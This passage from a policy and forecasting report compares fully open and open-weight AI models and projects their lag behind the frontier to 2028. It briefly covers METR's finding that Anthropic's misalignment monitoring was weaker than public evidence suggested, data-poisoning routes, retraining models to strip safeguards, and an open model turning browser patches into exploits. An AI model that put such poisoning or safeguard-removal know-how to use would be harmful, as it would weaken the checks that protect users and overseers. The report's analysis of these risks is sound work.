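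METR's first large review suggests how valuable this can be. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Research on Olmo could not have revealed that. But readers can't see the examples, so they have to rely on METR's account.

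Governments can demand access without a company's consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to provide information and can evaluate the models itself, including through access to source code. It can ask for far more than the public summary of training data contains.

| | Fully open model | Open-weight model | Evaluators inside a company | Government inspectors |
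| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can look | Anyone | Anyone | People the company admits | Officials |
| Strongest model they can study | Well behind the frontier | 4 to 9 months behind | The company's own best models | Models on the market |
| Training data | All of it | None | Whatever the agreement covers | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Can others repeat the finding? | Yes | Yes, unless it concerns the data | Rarely | Rarely |
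| Who can limit publication | Nobody | Nobody | The company, in part | The government |

Inside access is clearly better for finding out whether a particular frontier model is dangerous today, but it is worse for building public knowledge, since a handful of people chosen by the company learn things they can't fully share. Inside access and open training data also support each other. An evaluator who wants to search a company's training data for poison or leaked test questions would use software developed on open corpora, and would probably have learned to use it there.

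It may be technically possible to let outsiders check training data without publishing it. To find out which bugs were in The Stack v2, Al-Kaswan and colleagues used a 90-gigabyte fingerprint of the 68-terabyte collection, called a Data Portrait. It shows whether a passage of about 100 characters was probably in the data without revealing anything else, and gives a false alarm about once in a thousand lookups. If a closed developer published such a fingerprint, outsiders could check for benchmark questions or private records. Copyright owners could also check for their books, so companies would probably publish one only if a law required it. A regulator could instead hold the fingerprint and answer requests.

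### The risks of weights and the risks of data

Openness has drawbacks, which differ for weights and for data. Once a developer publishes weights, it can't get them back. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can patch the model, block users or switch it off, but every downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working, unmonitored. An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, makes this point. Fully open models carry the same risk as other open-weight models of equal ability, but they have so far posed less risk because they are weaker.

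Publishing ordinary web text adds little to this, because the text is already public and someone who wants to misuse it still has to train a model. But open data does create some risks of its own:

- It can help people attack a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues think that good text for retraining a filtered model may be a bottleneck for attackers, since their own biology data came from a project that cost over $200,000. They withheld the set of documents their filter had removed. They did publish their code and the unfiltered mixture, so a determined person could probably rebuild much of it.
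- It can help people poison future models. Someone who knows which sites a project collects can plant text there and later check whether it got in. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.
- It makes personal and offensive material easier to find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own search tool.

Post-training data is more worrying to publish than web text. Expert demonstrations in virology and reinforcement learning environments that train models to break into computers contain scarce skill in a ready-to-use form. A fully open developer that built them would have good reason to keep them private, which conflicts with a strict definition of full openness. This conflict will grow as more of a model's ability comes from post-training. A sensible rule might be to publish everything by default, list anything withheld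 and explain why.

### The American debate over restrictions

American policy has mostly favoured open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them, and the Energy Department is now paying for some.

The main argument for restrictions is that if a closed model gains a dangerous ability, anyone will probably be able to download a model with the same ability within a year, whatever precautions the closed company took. Supporters of open models answer that defenders need strong models too, and that outsiders find flaws in models they can inspect. They also argue that restrictions only in the US would leave the field to Chinese companies, which release most of the leading open-weight models.

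Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, whose former chief executive Jensen Huang championed open models, gains when free models bring it customers. American companies that sell closed models would gain if customers had fewer free alternatives.

Legislators could limit what American developers release or what Americans use. A limit on release would apply to Ai2 and Nvidia but not Moonshot. A limit on use would cover Chinese models, but criminals would ignore it. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, is a narrow limit on use that would stop most federal agencies from using AI from China and a few other countries.

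Current fully open models would probably escape a restriction based on training compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires transparency but doesn't restrict releases, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Apertus 1.5 70B used about a fourteenth of that, and K2-Horizon's flagship about a fortieth. But a project large enough to reach the frontier would exceed that threshold, so restricting the release of weights above it would allow fully open models only while they weren't competitive.

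Such a rule needn't cover the data. A developer could publish its corpus and recipe, keep the weights on its own servers and let people query the model there, as they already can with OLMoTrace on Ai2's website. Outsiders could trace answers to the training data, look for contamination and train smaller versions with parts of the data removed. They could not examine the model's internal states or run it privately. Anyone with enough money could still train a copy, but at the frontier that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would stop most criminals but not a hostile government.

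## Forecasts, and what would change them

Restrictions like these matter for fully open models only if those models get close to the frontier. Most published forecasts are about open-weight models, and most forecasters expect the gap between those models and the frontier to stay about the same.

### What forecasters expect

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote that by far the most likely outcome is for the best open models to stay 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. His argument is mainly about resources. He told Turing Post in early 2026 that the leading Chinese labs have about as much talent as OpenAI and Anthropic but much less computing power and less money to buy data. He thinks open models could still win, but only with a basic change in how people build them. Training might become a hundred times cheaper, or developers might learn to swap and share experts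 between models, which FlexOlmo does on a small scale.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) explains that followers have kept up so far by buying reinforcement learning environments at a steep discount, after American companies have paid very high prices for them when new. This works well for coding, where public code is plentiful. Lambert expects it to work less well in accounting, law and health care, where data are more private. The tasks that developers focus on also change every 12 to 18 months, so a follower may master one skill just as the leaders move on to the next.

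Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also by Lambert, makes two checkable predictions. He expects American closed laboratories to draw clearly ahead, partly because they can train on how people use their coding agents. He also expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, possibly by late 2026, and their models to suffer 3 to 9 months later, which would mostly be in 2027.

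He said he was surprised that the gap hadn't already widened, and on general tests it still hasn't. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek R1 and 71 for Llama 3.1 405B. The gap is larger for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

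Lambert thinks open models will do best as cheap, specialised tools. Companies that build agents have told him they want small models that can do one repetitive task quickly for a fraction of a frontier model's price. He predicts in Interconnects that the businesses built around open models will eventually be worth far more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, with that value spread over many companies. This would give developers a reason to build good small models without trying to match the frontier.

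SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about open models catching up. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and then 4.8 months for agents. Another halving would bring it to 2.4 months.

But three eras are a short trend, and closed developers also sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Catching up took about two closed releases in the reasoning era and nearly three in the agent era, so it didn't get faster by that measure. SemiAnalysis also reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on its own set of tests, but its staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

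Mozilla is the most optimistic. In September 2026 it described the best open model as three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. It also fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models led by about 4.4 months, but the task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, around August 2027.

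Extending trend lines like this has a poor record. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 separate tests was just under five months and had barely changed. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but most other skills had fallen slightly further behind. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

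Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, predicted in December 2023 that open models would match the best closed ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o at the end of that year, but OpenAI had already moved ahead with o1. Delangue was roughly right about the level open models would reach, but he underestimated how far the frontier would move by then.

### A forecast for fully open models in 2028

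All these forecasts concern open-weight models. Lambert doesn't expect published data to attract many more users, and he told Turing Post that businesses gain much more from a better model than from a fully open one. A forecast for fully open models has to add two more delays:

total lag = a + b + w

Here a is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, b is how far the best new fully open model trails open-weight models at release, and w is the time since that release. The w term matters because the best fully open model falls another month behind each month it has no successor.

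K2-Horizon gives a worked example. SemiAnalysis found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release, so a is 6. K2-Horizon came out three months after GLM-5.2 and was about level with it on its developers' coding and agent tests, so b is 3. Adding the three months since K2-Horizon's release puts it about 12 months behind the closed frontier in December 2026, on tests that favour it.

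A less flattering baseline for December 2028 uses these values:

- For a, 6 months, which is inside the measured range of four to nine.
- For b, 7.5 months, halfway between K2-Horizon's 3 and Olmo 3.1's 12.
- For w, 4.5 months, half of the nine months between the releases of Olmo 3.1 and K2-Horizon.

These add up to a lag of 18 months. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so if that lag held, a fully open model would reach its level around May 2028.

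The baseline assumes that fully open developers increase their computing as fast as the frontier does, and so far they haven't. By the usual approximation, BLOOM took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations in 2022 and Apertus 1.5 70B took 7.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The largest fully open run has therefore doubled in size each year, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. The lag should then grow by

12 × (1 − ln g ÷ ln G) months a year

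where g and G are the yearly growth of effective computing for fully open developers and for the frontier. Effective computing means the number of operations multiplied by how much better algorithms make each one. An older Epoch AI estimate is that algorithms improve about threefold a year. If everyone gets that improvement, g is 2 × 3 = 6 and G is 5 × 3 = 15. In a year, fully open developers advance as far as the frontier did in about eight months, so they fall four months further behind.

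The same reasoning gives a rough check on current lags. Olmo 3.1 used about a hundredth of the frontier's training compute at the time, and frontier compute takes about 20 months to grow a hundredfold. Olmo's measured lags add up to 16 to 21 months, so the formula fits well. For K2-Horizon, the formula gives 22 months, about twice the lag its developers' tests suggest. Distillation and the choice of tests probably each explain part of the difference.

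The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at the baseline.

| Assumption | Total lag in December 2028, in months |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18 |
| Open-weight models are 4 months behind closed ones | 16 |
| Open-weight models are 9 months behind | 21 |
| Fully open models come out 3 months behind open-weight ones, like K2-Horizon | 14 |
| They come out 12 months behind, like Olmo 3.1 | 23 |
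| A new best fully open model arrives every 4 months | 16 |
| One arrives every 18 months | 23 |
| Fully open developers' computing doubles each year | 26 |
| Their budgets stay fixed, so only cheaper chips help | 29 |

The lag would be 9 months if every assumption turned out favourably and about 41 if every one turned out badly. A range of 12 to 30 months seems reasonable. The computing trend suggests the upper part of that range, and K2-Horizon's results suggest the lower part. The open-weight lag could also vary more than the table allows, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

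Fully open models would still be far behind on the same-date test. The frontier has recently gained one to two points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an 18-month lag would mean a gap of 18 to 36 points, and the whole range of lags would give 12 to 60 points. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Unless something unusual happens, the chance that a fully open model leads or ties on the same day is close to zero.

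The lag test is easier to pass. There is perhaps a one in ten chance of a total lag below nine months, which is about what open-weight models have achieved on private benchmarks. That would require a fully open developer that is as good as the K2 team and releases a new model several times a year.

Fully open models should compare best with open-weight models of the same size, which they will probably trail by 0 to 12 months. Below 10 billion active parameters, they are already about level in mathematics. AMD pretrained Instella-MoE for roughly $270,000, so several groups can afford to try. Some fully open model will more likely than not lead its size class on an independent index at some point in 2028. Fully open models will probably still trail in factual knowledge, where the restrictions on publishable text seem to matter most.

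### What could overturn the forecast

#### A government pays at frontier scale

By the lower estimate, a frontier training run costs about $0.8 billion in December 2026. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a run would cost about $10 billion in December 2028, and the experiments would cost several times more than the run. At the same growth rates, spending ten times as much would shorten the lag by about 10 months, and shortening it by 18 months would take about 58 times as much. If five laboratories shared their experiments perfectly, each laboratory's budget would go 2.9 times as far, which would shorten the lag by only about five months.

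Time is a bigger problem than money. A government that approved the spending in 2027 would still need to get chips, hire people who have run large training projects, and train at least one model it could learn from. The main sign of progress would be a contract, signed before the end of 2027, for at least $10 billion of computing that requires the developer to publish its training data. No government has proposed both that much spending and that requirement, and the chance that government funding produces such a model at the frontier by 2028 is probably below 3%.

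#### An open-weight developer publishes its data

If a leading open-weight developer published all its training data, that would remove b and cut the total lag to roughly 6 to 9 months. This would change the forecast most for the least money. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, since it already releases much of its data.

If Lambert is right about funding, a Chinese company in financial trouble might also publish its training data, either to stay relevant or as a condition of receiving state money. But it could just as well stop releasing weights, and Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving that way.

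There is perhaps a one in ten chance that a top-ten open-weight model will come with all its training data by the end of 2028. This is easy to check because Artificial Analysis would give such a model 3 points for data access on its Openness Index.

#### Progress levels off

If the frontier stopped moving at the end of 2026 and fully open developers kept improving, they would catch up around mid-2028 in the baseline case, or in early 2029 if their computing power only doubled each year. This assumes that whatever stopped the leaders would not stop open developers before they reached the same point.

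The evidence suggests that frontier progress is accelerating. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI has also published its base models' log-perplexity on held-out code from its own software, a measure of prediction error that falls as models improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), with a colleague at METR, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the data as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining has not plateaued.

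Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's products improved a great deal in those years through post-training and reasoning, so a plateau in one stage of training doesn't mean a plateau in the models. He also mentions reasons to doubt the measurements, including the small amount of held-out text and a change in how the models split text into tokens.

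Companies could also slow down on purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes log-perplexity as a shared measure that could support future agreements on pace. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms of the September 2026 White House accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A real plateau would keep the leading score on Epoch AI's index flat for at least two quarters. One quarter isn't enough, because the index barely moved between August and mid-November 2025 and then started rising again.

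#### The law requires developers to disclose their data

The effect of a disclosure law would depend on what developers had to disclose. Better versions of the summaries the EU already requires would hardly change the lag of fully open models, because they don't give open developers the data itself. A law requiring developers to publish their full datasets would make every open-weight model fully open and let fully open developers train on closed companies' data.

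The second kind of duty is very unlikely by 2028, since legislators would have to override copyright, privacy and trade secret protections all at once. An early sign would be a revised European Commission template that requires exact mixture proportions or access to the datasets. If developers responded by withholding weights from the EU, the law could leave Europeans with fewer open models than before.

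#### A government bans open releases

The US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Lambert expects calls for a ban to return after each alarming closed model, but thinks bans can't work in practice. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for millions of users, so another country would train one and release it.

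Open models are also giving supporters of a ban new arguments. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

A ban above 10²⁶ training operations wouldn't directly affect the baseline forecast. If the largest fully open run kept doubling in size each year, it would use only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in December 2028. The indirect effect would be larger, because fully open developers use open-weight models as teachers. Without new ones, they would have to rely on ageing models or on closed ones whose terms may forbid this use. The same would happen if the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, which seems more likely than an effective ban. The sign of such a shift would be two or more of the leading Chinese developers keeping their best models closed for a whole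 release cycle.

### AI that does AI research

All the numbers so far assume that the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace and that people do most of the research. Both assumptions are getting weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at these changes, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the pace has lasted. METR's range for the speedup is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

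Cotra works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. Compute growth hasn't doubled, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so the amount of work must have risen 4 to 9 times.
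3. Later discoveries are harder than earlier ones, so keeping up the pace now takes perhaps 10 times the work.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

#### How it could widen the gap

If the whole closed frontier has moved at double speed since October 2025 and fully open developers get no faster, the lag in December 2028 would be 28 months instead of 18. On the baseline, a fully open model in December 2026 is at the frontier's level of June 2025. It would take four more months to reach the October 2025 level, and after that each month of its progress would cover only half a month of the frontier's. By December 2028 it would reach the level of August 2026. The gap in index points would grow much more than the lag, since each month of lag would represent twice as much progress.

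Closed companies also use their best models before anyone else can. SemiAnalysis notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, it had the model for about 114 days before Fable came out. Lambert expects companies to delay access to their best models further, partly to stop rivals from distilling them.

Such delays would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Every lag here is measured against the strongest publicly available model, so when a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, the measured gap shrinks while the real one grows. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once the data include unreleased models. A longer wait between the end of training and public release would be a sign of this, and companies sometimes disclose that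 wait in safety reports.

#### How it could narrow the gap

A small team can pay for Claude or GPT like anyone else. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs. The biggest benefit to fully open projects might be in engineering. They are short of people who can work out why a large training run has gone wrong, and an agent that could do this would replace some of the staff they can't hire.

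But the same tool helps everyone, so it doesn't narrow the gap. In Cotra's simple model, ten times the work makes any laboratory's research about three times as productive, whether it has a thousand chips or a million. A laboratory with a hundredth of the computing power would still produce a tenth as much research. The closed companies also have better models than the ones they sell and can run far more copies of them.

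Public models also can't yet do the part of research that produces new ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two of them could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

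Not every closed company reports the same speed-up. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In a late November interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile.

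Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that computing limits research. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips for experiments will slow progress later. If it does, the closed companies' advantage would shrink back towards their advantage in chips, which is still very large. Lambert called it overblown to claim that self-improvement gives closed laboratories an unassailable lead, but he wrote that early in 2026, before METR's assessment.

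On this evidence, AI-assisted research will probably widen the gap. If the acceleration spreads across the frontier and lasts, 28 months is a better guess for the gap in December 2028 than 18. The next Olmo will be a good test of whether AI-assisted research narrows the gap instead, because Ai2 published how much computing it used to develop Olmo 3. If a much smaller team gets a similar improvement with far fewer development hours, public models are helping fully open developers more than this forecast assumes.
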